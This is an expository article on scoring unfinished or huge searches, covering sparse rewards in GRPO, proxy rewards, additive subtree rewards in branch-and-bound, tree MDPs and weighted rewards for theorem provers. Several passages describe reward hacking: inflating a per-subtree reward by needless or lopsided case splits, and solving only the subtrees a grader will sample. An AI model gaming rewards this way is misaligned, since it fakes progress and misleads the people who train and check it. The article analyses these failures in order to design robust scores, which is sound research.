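# Measuring progress on search problems too large to solve: subtree rewards, proxy scores and how they fail

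## Scoring a search that cannot be finished

In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating candidate answers and testing them. A chess program searches for a good move, a theorem prover for a proof, a route planner for a short route. Search requires only a way to recognise a solution, not a method for constructing one. Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that a program with such a test can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer, but that this nearly always takes too long to be useful.

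A search is usually pictured as a tree. The root is the original problem, each branch is a choice, and each node is the situation that a run of choices leads to. A node together with everything below it is a subtree. Shannon (1950) drew a small example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the tree ends in nine positions, each scored by how good it is for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White should play the one worth +1.

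A learning system improves its choices with experience. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes actions in an environment and receives a feedback signal, the reward (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent chooses each action by a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to raise the expected sum of rewards. Evolutionary search instead scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them to make the next generation. A candidate's score is its fitness, which *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes as normally a measure of progress towards a goal. The program, trained model or person that assigns a reward or fitness is the evaluator.

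Both methods need a number for each attempt. For some goals nobody can supply the right number, and the reasons differ.

### Why some goals resist a full check

Sometimes a search has too many cases to check. Suppose the goal is a game strategy that wins whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has ten possible replies a turn for twenty turns. The strategy fixes its own moves, so only the replies branch, but that still makes 10^20 lines of play. A computer checking a billion lines a second would need about 3,000 years. Finding the strategy is harder, because the player's own alternatives branch too. For chess, Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply. He also assumed a game of 40 such pairs, which gives 10^120 variations.

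Sampling is of limited help here because it estimates how the strategy does against random replies, while the goal is a strategy that works against every reply. If the strategy loses on one line in ten billion, a million random games will almost certainly show no losses. But there are still ten billion losing lines, and a strong opponent will look for one.

Other goals are easy to check one attempt at a time. For example, a proof checker can determine exactly whether a finished proof is valid. But success is so rare that almost every attempt scores zero. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

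Finally, a search may have no final state. Lehman and Stanley give the example of artificial-life research, where programmers build simulated worlds with no final objective beyond survival and replication and hope for something like the unbounded invention of natural evolution. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines a process as open-ended for an observer if, after any given time, it will eventually produce something new to that observer. Such a process never ends, so an evaluator never has a finished product to grade.

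It is not obvious what a score for such a process should track. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, require the output to be novel and learnable. Novel means that later products keep getting harder to predict from a fixed point in the past, and learnable means that seeing more of the history makes them easier to predict. A television that switches at random between unrelated kinds of noise fails the test, since old channels don't help predict the next one. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead measure the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward, and call an environment open-ended if some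 agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. An agent choosing from a fixed list of n actions cannot do this, because specifying the best action never takes more than log n of information. This definition captures improvement better than novelty does, but it does not provide a score that the designer of an artificial world could use. It presupposes a reward and so far covers only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy payoff.

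### What an all-or-nothing reward teaches

Suppose a search has four choices in a row, with ten options at each and one correct sequence. The reward is 1 for that sequence and 0 for anything else. A policy that guesses succeeds with probability p = 1/10,000. If it makes eight attempts, and the best gets only the first three choices right while the worst gets none right, all eight score 0.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, compares each attempt with the average of its group. It makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. Here the average is 0, every difference from the average is 0, and the rewards leave the policy where it was. The attempt that came within one choice of the answer has taught it nothing. Scoring failures as −1 would not help, because the average would drop to −1 as well. Had one attempt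 succeeded, the average would have been 1/8, and the differences would have been +7/8 for the success and −1/8 for each failure. (GRPO also rescales these differences, which doesn't affect the point.)

A group of G attempts therefore teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of this as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

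which is close to Gp when p is near zero. In the example that comes to 8/10,000, so about one group in 1,250 carries any signal. Add a fifth choice and it is one in 12,500. The wait for a first lesson grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

Even at much higher success rates, a lot of training is still wasted. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that with a 10% chance of success and eight attempts, 43% of groups carry no signal. In an actual training set-up it describes, 18.34% of groups scored zero on every attempt. Such groups may also do some harm. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the policy, and when a group's rewards cancel out, only that penalty still acts on the policy. On hard problems, according to *VeriGate* (2026), the policy can then drift or even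 unlearn what it has learned.

A cleverer training method may not get around this. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried four methods on a simple path search. A small language model received a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, all leaving a common centre, and had to output the path from the centre to a given end point. The model never succeeded before training, and it did not learn to under any of the four methods. Two of the methods scored each step by how much it changed the chance of eventual success, which they estimated by letting a model finish the attempt many times. In the standard set-up no continuation succeeded, so the step scores were zero too. On a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success, all four methods worked. The model learned the hard task when easier graphs were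 mixed into the training data, with the reward unchanged, though only some easier graphs worked.

Once an attempt succeeds, a further problem is credit assignment, the task of working out which of many earlier choices caused a good or bad outcome. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the example of a chess program that receives +1, −1 or 0 at the end of a game. A win is certainly not due to the last move alone, but spreading the credit evenly can also be wrong. Pignatelli and colleagues sketch a toy problem in which the agent makes several choices but the first alone determines the outcome, so crediting the later ones is a mistake.

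Minsky gave the classic statement of the problem and illustrated it with a system that R. M. Friedberg had built to write very simple programs, such as one that computes the logical AND of two bits. The system generated 64-instruction programs at random, and whenever one worked, it raised the chance that each of its instructions would reappear in the same position. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that it failed because it rewarded instructions one by one, when the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

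He also quoted Allen Newell's doubt that the result of a whole game, "win, lose or draw", gives a machine enough information to learn from in the time available. This proved too pessimistic for chess once far more computing power was available. Hughes and colleagues note that chess programs that learn by playing themselves have reached or passed human level. The difficulty has returned with longer tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes language models that work through 10 to more than 100 rounds of action and response, often producing 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (word fragments), and receive a single reward at the end. If a wrong action in the third round ruins the task, the simplest methods penalise it as much as the dozens of correct actions that followed.

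### Objective, proxy reward, progress measure

A designer who cannot score the goal, or who learns nothing from the score, needs a substitute. It helps to distinguish three terms. The objective is what the designer wants from the search, whether or not anyone can compute it. A proxy reward is a computable score that stands in for the objective in training or selection. A progress measure is a number that shows how far an unfinished search has come.

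In chess the objective might be a strategy that no opponent can beat. Shannon suggested adding up the pieces on each side, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus corrections for things like weak pawns. If a program is trained to raise that total, the total is a proxy reward. The result of a game against one particular opponent is also a proxy, because a program can beat that opponent without being unbeatable. A progress measure, by contrast, would estimate the share of the game tree that a program has already dealt with in trying to settle whether White can force a win. That share could reach 90% and still give no indication of whether White can.

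Progress is also different from work. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021) define a measure of progress as an estimate of the fraction of a computation that is complete, and a measure of work as a count of operations, such as the number of nodes visited. Work is easy to count, but the count includes operations that turn out to have been useless. They judged that no progress measure proposed for branch-and-bound, an exact method for optimization problems, was effective in practice.

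A progress measure, such as a program's estimated share of completed work, becomes a proxy reward when a designer starts rewarding the program for increasing it. Progress of a sort doesn't require an objective. Minsky imagined a device that picks the better of any two results. If its choices are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), one can ask a machine to do as well as it can in a given time, even though nobody has defined a goal. For a search with no final state, such comparisons may be all that is available.

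### What a substitute score must do

A useful substitute score has to take little compute, distinguish between partial results, rank candidates in the same order as the true objective, and keep ranking them that way while a search optimizes the score.

A substitute score is useful because it takes less computation, and it must take very little because learning needs a great many scores. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which Minsky thought the outstanding game-player of its day, had too little computing time to play out a whole game for each step of learning, so it needed a signal at every move.

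The all-or-nothing reward failed to tell partial results apart. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of the evolutionary program-writing system AlphaEvolve, warns that a coarse score, such as matches won in a tournament, creates large plateaus of tied candidates, on which the system cannot distinguish a near-miss from a poor solution. Minsky had already described this problem as the mesa phenomenon, named after the flat-topped hills, in which most small changes to a candidate leave its score unchanged, so a search that takes small steps wanders aimlessly.

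A score can also rank every answer correctly and still be nearly flat, for example by giving three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of such scores over the outputs a language model's policy is likely to produce. They proved that the training time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Other things equal, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold, however accurate the ranking. In their experiments, a proxy with higher variance sometimes did better than the true reward. The variance depends on the policy as well as the score, so a score that separates one system's attempts well may barely separate another's.

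Spread in the scores doesn't help, though, if their order is wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the objective's order of preference. Shannon's piece count fails in this way in the middle of an exchange. When White takes Black's queen, the count puts White a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon concluded that the count is meaningful only in quiet positions.

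Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is the corresponding failure in a learning system, where the system raises the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the objective, or harms it. Suppose the objective is to win matches, and the designer scores each candidate by its number of wins plus a tie-breaking bonus, which is the share of available points it scored multiplied by a weight w. One candidate wins three matches with 40% of the points, and another wins two with 90%. With w = 0.5, the candidate with more wins leads by 3.2 to 2.45. With w = 5, it trails by 5.0 to 6.5, and the search favors candidates that score many points but lose matches. Google Cloud recommends a weight below 1, so that one more win always outranks any number of points.

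That repair works because wins can be counted and kept in the formula. When the objective cannot be measured, a designer can only compare the proxy with the available evidence, which comes mostly from ordinary candidates. Wang and colleagues note that a high proxy reward does correspond to real quality early in training, but that strong optimization pushes a policy towards kinds of output the evaluator has rarely encountered. A proxy may therefore pass every comparison made before the search begins and still misrank what the search finds.

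## Rewards that add up over subtrees

The simplest score for a search tree gives each node a number and adds the numbers up. Researchers have studied such scores closely in branch-and-bound, an exact optimization method. The search finishes on problems of moderate size, so they can check whether choices that looked good locally produced a good search overall.

### How branch-and-bound works

Branch-and-bound handles problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a shipper has to pack 5 units of goods as cheaply as possible. A large crate holds 3 units and costs 5, and a small crate holds 2 units and costs 4.

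The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easier problem called the relaxation. The cheapest plan is now 1⅔ large crates, at a cost of 8.33. Nobody can buy two-thirds of a crate, but 8.33 is still useful as a lower bound, because no real plan can cost less.

Next the solver branches on a variable with a fractional value, here the number of large crates. It creates two subproblems, one with at most one large crate and one with at least two. Every real plan falls into one of them. In the first, the relaxation gives one crate of each size at a cost of 9. These are whole numbers, so this plan becomes the incumbent, the best complete solution found so far. In the second, the relaxation gives a cost of 10, so no plan there can beat 9 and the solver discards it. No subproblem remains open, so the solver has proved that 9 is optimal with a tree of three nodes.

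The solver generally closes a node when its relaxation has no solution, when its lower bound shows that it cannot beat the incumbent, or when its relaxed solution already consists of whole numbers. Otherwise it branches again. The node selection rule determines which open node to visit next, and the branching rule determines which variable to split on. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) cites earlier work in which naive branching made solving more than eight times slower.

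Users want a short solving time, but researchers usually train and compare branching rules on the number of nodes, because it does not depend on the computer. This proxy can mislead. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong branching, a rule that tries out the candidate variables before choosing one, needed an average of 35.8 nodes on one set of problems and took 12.93 seconds. A neural network trained to imitate it needed 133.8 nodes but took only 0.90 seconds. Node counts are therefore a fair comparison only between rules that take about the same time per node.

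### When small subtrees make a small tree

Etheve, Alès and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Variable Selection in a Branch and Bound Algorithm*, trained a branching rule with an additive subtree reward, a score in which a node's value is its own cost plus the values of its subtrees. Each node costs 1, so

$$V(\text{node}) = 1 + V(\text{left}) + V(\text{right}),$$

with V = 1 for a node that the solver closes without branching. V is just the number of nodes in the subtree, and the aim is to make it small. Once the search is over, a program can read off V for every node by counting. Each branching decision then has its own score, where an all-or-nothing reward would give one number to the whole run.

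Etheve and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that a rule which makes every subtree as small as possible does not always make the whole tree as small as possible. This is because subtrees share the incumbent. A good solution found in one subtree lets the solver discard nodes in another, so a decision can affect the size of a subtree it does not belong to.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the root has a left and a right child. The solver always visits the open node that looks most promising, so it moves back and forth between the two sides. It can branch in two ways on the left.

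- Branching on variable A gives a left subtree of 3 nodes, but the node containing the best solution looks unpromising. The solver leaves it until last and meanwhile explores 15 nodes on the right. The total is 1 + 3 + 15 = 19.
- Branching on variable B gives a left subtree of 5 nodes, and the solver finds the best solution there almost at once. With that incumbent it closes the right side after 3 nodes. The total is 1 + 5 + 3 = 9.

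A learner that scores the decision by the left subtree alone will choose A, and the tree will be more than twice as large.

If the solver searches depth-first, it finishes the left side before it starts on the right. Whichever variable it used, it already has the best solution from the left when it reaches the right, so it needs 3 nodes there. The totals are now 7 for A and 9 for B, so the smaller subtree is the better choice.

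Proposition 2 generalises this: under depth-first search, the whole tree is as small as possible when every subtree is. The proof is short. At some point in the search the solver has closed |C| nodes and has k open nodes, s₁ to s_k, listed in the order in which it will visit them. Because the search is depth-first, it completes the whole subtree under s₁ before it touches s₂. The final size of the tree is

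$$V = |C| + \sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i(s_i \mid z_{i-1}),$$

where z_{i−1} is the cost of the incumbent when the solver arrives at s_i, and V_i is the size of the subtree it then builds there.

The branching decisions under s₁ cannot change |C|, since the nodes in C are already closed. They can affect the later subtrees only through z₁, the incumbent value after the subtree under s₁ is solved. However it branches, an exact solver finds the best solution under s₁ if that solution improves on the old incumbent, and otherwise keeps the old incumbent. So z₁ is the lower of the two objective values under every branching rule. The later incumbent values, z₂ and so on, are also the same for every rule, so every term after the first is constant with respect to the decisions under s₁. Minimizing the total therefore means minimizing the size of the subtree under s₁, and the same argument applies to each later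 node when the solver reaches it.

The proof depends on the solver finishing each subtree exactly. If it stopped at a time limit, or accepted solutions within 1% of the best, its branching choices could affect the incumbent it left behind. The subtrees must also share nothing except the incumbent, so the solver can't derive new constraints in one subtree and use them in another.

Etheve and colleagues trained their rule by repeatedly solving a problem with the current network, picking some variables at random. They counted the nodes under each decision and adjusted the network to predict those counts. Large trees would have dominated the training, so they divided each tree's errors by its size. They tested the method on two families of planning problems from the French electricity company EDF, with 200 problems for training and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The best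 version of the network built smaller trees than strong branching on both families. It also matched or beat the commercial solver CPLEX, which they had restricted to depth-first search with some of its other techniques switched off. These problems were easy. On harder ones, a network that starts with random choices builds exponentially large trees, and the solver must finish each tree to get any counts from it.

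### Tree Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning normally models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action and moves to one next state that depends only on the current state and the action. Branching fits this model poorly because one action produces two subproblems, and the solver must deal with both. Treating the entire search tree as the state would give each action a single next state again, but that state would keep growing, and the learner would attribute everything that happens after a decision partly to that decision.

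*Learning to Branch with Tree MDPs* (Scavuzzo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) generalised the approach of Etheve and colleagues. In a tree Markov decision process, each action leads from one state to two child states. The central requirement, the tree Markov property, is that what happens in a subtree depends only on the state and action immediately above it. For branch-and-bound, a state consists of a subproblem and the incumbent's objective value when the solver reaches that subproblem.

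When the property holds, a learner can credit each action with the rewards of its descendants and ignore everything else. Scavuzzo and colleagues proved that the gradient of the expected total reward, which is the direction in which training should change the policy π, is

$$\nabla V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \nabla \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \sum_{j \in d_i} r(s_j)\Big],$$

where the first sum runs over all nodes at which the solver branched, and d_i is the set of descendants of node i. With a reward of −1 per node, the inner sum is minus the number of nodes below the decision. In the ordinary version of the formula, it runs over all nodes that the solver visits later, wherever they are. Scavuzzo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tree of nine nodes. One decision in it produces two children, which the solver closes at once, so the tree version scores it −2. The ordinary version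 scores the same decision −3 or −6, depending on the order of the search. The extra amount is noise as far as that decision is concerned.

The property does not hold automatically. Scavuzzo and colleagues give a counterexample in which the solver must find the smallest whole number that is at least 0.6. The relaxation gives 0.6, and the solver branches into x ≤ 0, which has no solution, and x ≥ 1, which gives x = 1. If it visits x ≤ 0 first, it has no incumbent at either child. If it visits x ≥ 1 first, it reaches x ≤ 0 with an incumbent of 1. The state at x ≤ 0 therefore depends on the visiting order, even though the parent and the action are the same.

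Depth-first search in a fixed order removes this ambiguity. So does giving the solver the optimal cost, but not the solution, at the start, because nothing it finds can then improve the bound it uses to discard nodes. Giving the optimal cost allows any search order and shortens training runs, but it requires solving each training problem beforehand, and the optimal cost isn't available for new problems. Strang and colleagues later argued that depth-first search is the only order under which a subtree's size depends only on its own subproblem, the best solution found before the search enters it (the incumbent), and the decisions inside it. That is right when the solver still has to find the optimum, as is normal.

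Scavuzzo and colleagues tested five families of synthetic problems. Crediting a branching decision with only its descendants usually gave slightly smaller trees than crediting it with every later node. The clearest gain was on large facility-location problems, where the average tree shrank from 679 nodes to 496 when the solver was given the optimal objective value during training. On the other four families, most differences were within a few per cent. All the reinforcement-learning agents did worse than imitation learning on four of the five families, often by a wide margin. They did better on multiple-knapsack problems, where the relaxation provides little information and strong branching is a poor rule to imitate. Better credit assignment made learning faster, but poor credit assignment was not the main obstacle to learning a good branching rule.

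*UNSAT Solver Synthesis via Monte Carlo Forest Search (2022)* applies the idea outside integer programming. It uses tree Markov decision processes for DPLL, an algorithm that decides whether a logical formula can be true by picking one variable at a time and trying both of its values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver has to refute both branches at every split. In the basic algorithm the subtrees share no incumbent, so node counts add up over subtrees regardless of the search order.

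### Looking several steps ahead

In October 2025, Strang and colleagues returned to an ordinary Markov decision process, which they call BBMDP. The state is the entire search tree, and each branching earns a reward of −2 because it adds two nodes. Under depth-first search, the value of a state is a sum over its open nodes, where each node contributes the negative of the size of the subtree the solver will build there. The learner therefore still needs only the current node and the incumbent.

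For a single step, this gives the same training rule as a tree Markov decision process. The two differ when the learner looks several steps ahead, which is a common way to speed up training. Take three branchings. Unless it closes a node on the way, a depth-first solver branches on the current node, then on one of its children, then on one of that child's children. It has added 6 nodes, and 4 are open. Applying the tree rule three times means branching on the node, on both children and on all four grandchildren. That adds 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 nodes and leaves 8 open. For k steps, the two rules are

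$$V = -2k + \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} V(o_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V = -(2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k) + \sum_{i=1}^{2^k} V(s_i),$$

where the o_i and s_i are the nodes left open.

Both expressions count the same subtree and would be equal if the node values were exact. But during training the values of the open nodes are estimates, and a depth-first solver never has those 8 nodes open together. It reaches the ones on the right only after finishing everything on the left, and by then it often has a better incumbent. The tree rule therefore trains the network on situations that do not occur in the search.

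Strang and colleagues tested their agent on four standard families of problems: set covering, combinatorial auctions, maximum independent set and multiple knapsack. Each family had 100 test problems of the size used in training and 100 larger ones. They mainly compared it with DQN-Retro, a 2022 agent that learns from single downward paths taken from finished trees. On the test problems, the new agent built trees with 27% fewer nodes than DQN-Retro and took 38% less time to solve them.

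The new formulation accounts for less than half of this improvement. In a separate comparison on set covering, the full agent averaged 158.9 nodes when it looked one step ahead and 152.3 when it looked three steps ahead. Without the new loss function, it averaged 175.8 and 172.3. The loss function therefore reduced the average by about 17 to 20 nodes, while looking further ahead reduced it by between 3 and 7. By contrast, the agent based on tree Markov decision processes got worse when it looked further ahead, as the theory suggests.

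The loss function matters because subtree sizes vary so much, in these experiments from 2 to about a million nodes. The network predicts a probability for each of a series of size ranges centred on powers of two, rather than the size itself, so an error by a factor of two counts about the same for a small subtree as for a large one. *TreeDQN* (Sorokin, Kostin and colleagues, 2023) handles the same problem by training on the logarithm of the size, which amounts to targeting the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. The method needed up to ten times less training data than earlier methods that learn only from fresh searches.

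Using the geometric mean of tree sizes as the training target is more stable, but it changes the goal slightly. Suppose one rule produces trees of 10 and 10,000 nodes on two problems, and another produces trees of 100 and 2,000. The first rule has the lower geometric mean, 316 against 447, but it visits 10,010 nodes in total, while the second visits only 2,100. If the goal is to minimise total computation, choosing by geometric mean gives the wrong rule.

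*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, November 2025) added planning. Its agent, PlanB&B, learns a model that predicts what the two children of a node will look like and whether the solver will have to branch on them. The agent uses this model to simulate small subtrees before choosing a variable. The value of a simulated state is the sum of the predicted values of all its open subtrees. A planner that evaluated the children one at a time could choose a variable because one child looked easy, even if the other child led to an enormous subtree that the solver would also have to search.

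PlanB&B roughly halved tree size and solving time compared with earlier reinforcement-learning agents, and the gap grew to a factor of three on larger problems. That comparison left out the October agent, but the two studies used the same benchmarks and largely the same baseline results, so their results can reasonably be compared. The table gives average solving times in seconds, first for the test problems and then for the larger ones.

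| Agent | Set covering | Auctions | Independent set | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 0.90 / 23.1 | 0.65 / 9.4 | 0.36 / 38.6 | 0.69 / 43.5 |
| DQN-Retro | 1.14 / 59.4 | 0.78 / 18.4 | 1.81 / 1863 | 0.67 / 79.5 |
| BBMDP agent | 0.77 / 46.4 | 0.62 / 11.8 | 0.69 / 81.3 | 0.66 / 109 |
| PlanB&B | 0.87 / 46.2 | 0.54 / 9.1 | 0.32 / 41.1 | 0.55 / 51.2 |

The agents that learned from subtree sizes are competitive on the test problems but transfer less well to larger ones. Across the four problem families, imitation learning took about half as long as the BBMDP agent on the larger problems. Strang and colleagues think the score is the main cause. On larger problems, a network that predicts subtree sizes has to predict sizes far greater than any in its training. An imitating network only has to predict which variable its teacher would choose, and that task changes less as problems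 grow.

Depth-first search can also make the solver do extra work. Until the solver finds the optimal solution, a better search order can save it a lot of work, but afterwards the order makes no difference. Strang and colleagues found that the imitation agent reached the optimum after about 29 nodes on the set-covering test problems and 514 on the larger ones, or 14% and 25% of the way through the search. On knapsack problems, it found the optimum only at the end. When the imitation agent also had to use depth-first search, PlanB&B beat it on both the test problems and the larger ones. Depth-first search, which makes the local score correct, therefore adds more work as problems grow, and large problems are where a substitute score is most needed.

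### Paying for solved subtrees

Penalizing an agent for each node works because branch-and-bound has to finish. An agent that may stop early gets the smallest penalty by giving up at the root. For a search too large to complete, it is more natural to reward the agent for what it has solved. The derivations below are illustrations, not published results, except where they mention a source.

Suppose a theorem prover earns one point for each subtree it solves. The payment for a solved node is

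$$R(\text{node}) = 1 + R(\text{left}) + R(\text{right}),$$

which is the formula for counting nodes again, except that the agent now wants to make it large. Say the prover can settle a statement about all whole numbers directly, for 1 point. If it first splits the statement into even and odd numbers and settles each case, it earns 3. If it keeps splitting every case for ten rounds, it earns 2,047 points for the same theorem. Paying only for the cases it settles directly would not help much, because there would still be 1,024 of them.

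Branch-and-bound limits this trick because the solver closes each node as soon as it can, so an agent could raise the count only by choosing poor variables to branch on. A prover that chooses its own case distinctions has no such limit. It can also earn more reward by splitting up an easy case than by solving a hard one, which gives it a reason to avoid hard cases altogether.

The remedy is to give each node a weight that it passes on to its children. The root has weight 1, and at every split

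$$w(\text{left}) + w(\text{right}) = w(\text{node}).$$

The agent earns a node's weight, w, when it settles that node directly, and nothing extra for finishing all the parts of a larger case. The total reward for fully solving a subtree therefore equals the weight of its top node. This is true by definition if the agent settles the top node directly. If it splits the node in two and earns each child's weight by solving that child's subtree, the two rewards add up to the parent's weight, so by induction the claim holds for trees of any depth. For example, after ten rounds of equal splitting, a theorem of weight 1 becomes 1,024 cases of weight 1/1,024 each. The agent earns 1 point for settling them all, the same as for settling the theorem at once.

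The reward should count each piece of weight only once. If the agent also received w for every larger case it completed, each level of splitting would add another full point, and ten rounds of splitting would bring the total to 11.

With the weights in place, needless splitting doesn't change the total reward. A small penalty per node makes the shorter solution strictly better. But after 20 equal splits, a node is worth about one-millionth of a point, and the agent will abandon it if the penalty for solving it is larger than that.

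A more serious weakness is that uneven splits can earn large rewards for little progress. Suppose both children always receive half the weight, and the prover separates a trivial case, such as the number 1, from all the rest. It earns 1/2 for proving that case, then 1/4 for doing the same with the number 2. After ten such steps it has earned 99.9% of the available reward without making progress on the general statement. The rule for dividing the weight therefore must not let the agent earn large shares by splitting off easy cases. If the number of cases is finite and known, the designer can give each child weight in proportion to the number of cases it contains. In a game where the opponent always has ten replies, each reply would receive a tenth of the weight, so a single line of play would earn very little. But this rule doesn't account for how difficult the cases are, and the last 1% could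 still take most of the work.

*SORREL* (Feng and Yang, 2024) has the closest published scheme. It defines the return of a branching decision as the average reward over all random walks that start at the node and move from parent to child until they reach the bottom of the tree. Each node is weighted in proportion to the probability that a walk reaches it. The probabilities of two children add up to that of their parent, so these are weights of the kind just described.

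Feng and Yang wanted a well-defined return for a process that branches, rather than a way to prevent needless splits. Their reward is the improvement in the lower bound. They proved that, on a finite tree, a designer can choose the probabilities to give the leaves any weights that add up to 1. They also discount later improvements, which favours raising the bound early and so tends to keep the tree small. However, they do not prove that the best policy for this score builds the smallest tree, whereas that has been proved for a node count under depth-first search.

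### Estimating the score from a sample

Additive scores have another practical advantage. Nobody has to evaluate every subtree in order to estimate the total. Suppose a search has divided a problem into N subtrees with weights w₁ to w_N that add up to 1. Let x_i be 1 if the agent's solution to subtree i passes a check and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i.$$

Draw n subtrees at random, with replacement, choosing subtree i with probability p_i each time. Every subtree with positive weight must have some chance of selection. Check only the ones drawn, and compute

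$$\hat S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{w_{I_j}\, x_{I_j}}{p_{I_j}},$$

where I_j is the subtree chosen in draw j. The average value of one term is Σ p_i · (w_i x_i / p_i), which is just S. The estimate is therefore unbiased: it may be too high or too low on a given occasion, but it is right on average. This is standard sampling theory, applied here to weighted subtrees. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the miss, is

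$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i^2 x_i}{p_i} - S^2\right)}.$$

The best simple choice is to draw each subtree with probability equal to its weight. The weights then cancel, the estimate is the share of drawn subtrees that passed, and the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}.$$

If the true score is 0.9, 100 checks give a standard error of 0.03, and 10,000 checks give 0.003. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of subtrees, so the estimate is as good for 10²⁰ subtrees as for a thousand. A program can sample subtrees without listing them all by walking down from the root and choosing each child with probability equal to its share of the parent's weight, as in the random walk of Feng and Yang.

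Drawing all subtrees with equal probability is also unbiased, but the estimates can be too noisy to be useful. Suppose one subtree has weight 0.5, another 999 share the rest equally, and the agent has solved all of them, so S = 1. Drawing subtrees in proportion to their weight gives an estimate of exactly 1 every time, but with 100 equally likely draws the standard error is about 1.6, larger than the score itself. Most samples miss the one large subtree and give an estimate near 0.5, and the few that include it give an estimate of 5 or more.

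The designer should draw the sample after the agent has finished, because an agent that could predict the sample would need to solve only those subtrees. If all the checks succeed, the estimate is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too confident. A better statement is that if 1% or more of the weight were unsolved, 300 independent draws would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

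Scavuzzo and colleagues used a related shortcut in training. Their gradient is a sum over the nodes of a tree, so they estimated it from a random sample of them. This reduced the network computation but not the search, because they still had to solve each problem completely to count each sampled node's descendants.

All of this depends on the score being a sum. If the goal requires every subtree to succeed, one failed subtree means the whole attempt fails, and random checks will usually miss rare failures, as in the earlier game strategy example.

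## Combining the values of subgoals that must all be met

When every part of a goal must succeed, a score for an unfinished attempt has to combine the values of the parts still unsolved. Branch-and-bound adds these values, while other systems multiply them or keep only the worst. These rules can rank the same two options in opposite orders.

### AND/OR trees

Researchers usually draw such a search as an AND/OR tree. An OR node is a choice and succeeds if any of its children does, while an AND node is a set of requirements and succeeds only if all its children do. In a game, positions where the intended winner is to move are OR nodes, because one winning move is enough. Positions where the opponent is to move are AND nodes, because the winner needs an answer to every reply. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei et al., 2023) describes a complete winning strategy as a solution tree,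 in which every line of play ends in a win.

Formal proofs have the same structure. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is a program that checks a proof step by step. The prover applies tactics, commands that either prove the current goal or replace it with subgoals. The choice of tactic is an OR node, and the subgoals it leaves form an AND node. For example, the induction tactic leaves a base case and an induction step, and both must be proved to prove the theorem.

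Taking the best child's value is a fairly clear choice at an OR node. The systems below differ mainly in how they combine the children's values at AND nodes.

### Sum, product and worst case

Suppose a prover can apply tactic X, which leaves three subgoals that need 5 steps each, or tactic Y, which leaves one subgoal that needs 12 steps. It has an 80% chance of proving each of X's subgoals within its time limit, and a 60% chance of proving Y's.

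| Rule | Tactic X | Tactic Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steps | 15 | 12 | Y |
| Longest branch | 5 | 12 | X |
| Product of probabilities | 0.51 | 0.60 | Y |
| Lowest probability | 0.80 | 0.60 | X |

Both rankings by steps are valid. The sum gives the length of the whole proof, which matters if one machine has to write it all. The longest branch gives the time needed if three machines work on the subgoals at once.

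The sum is accurate only if the subproofs share no steps. If all three of X's subproofs start with the same three-step lemma, the prover can prove it once and reuse it. The total is then 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 steps, so X gives the shorter proof after all. The length of the longest branch doesn't reflect the number of subgoals, so a tactic that left a hundred subgoals of 5 steps each would score the same as X.

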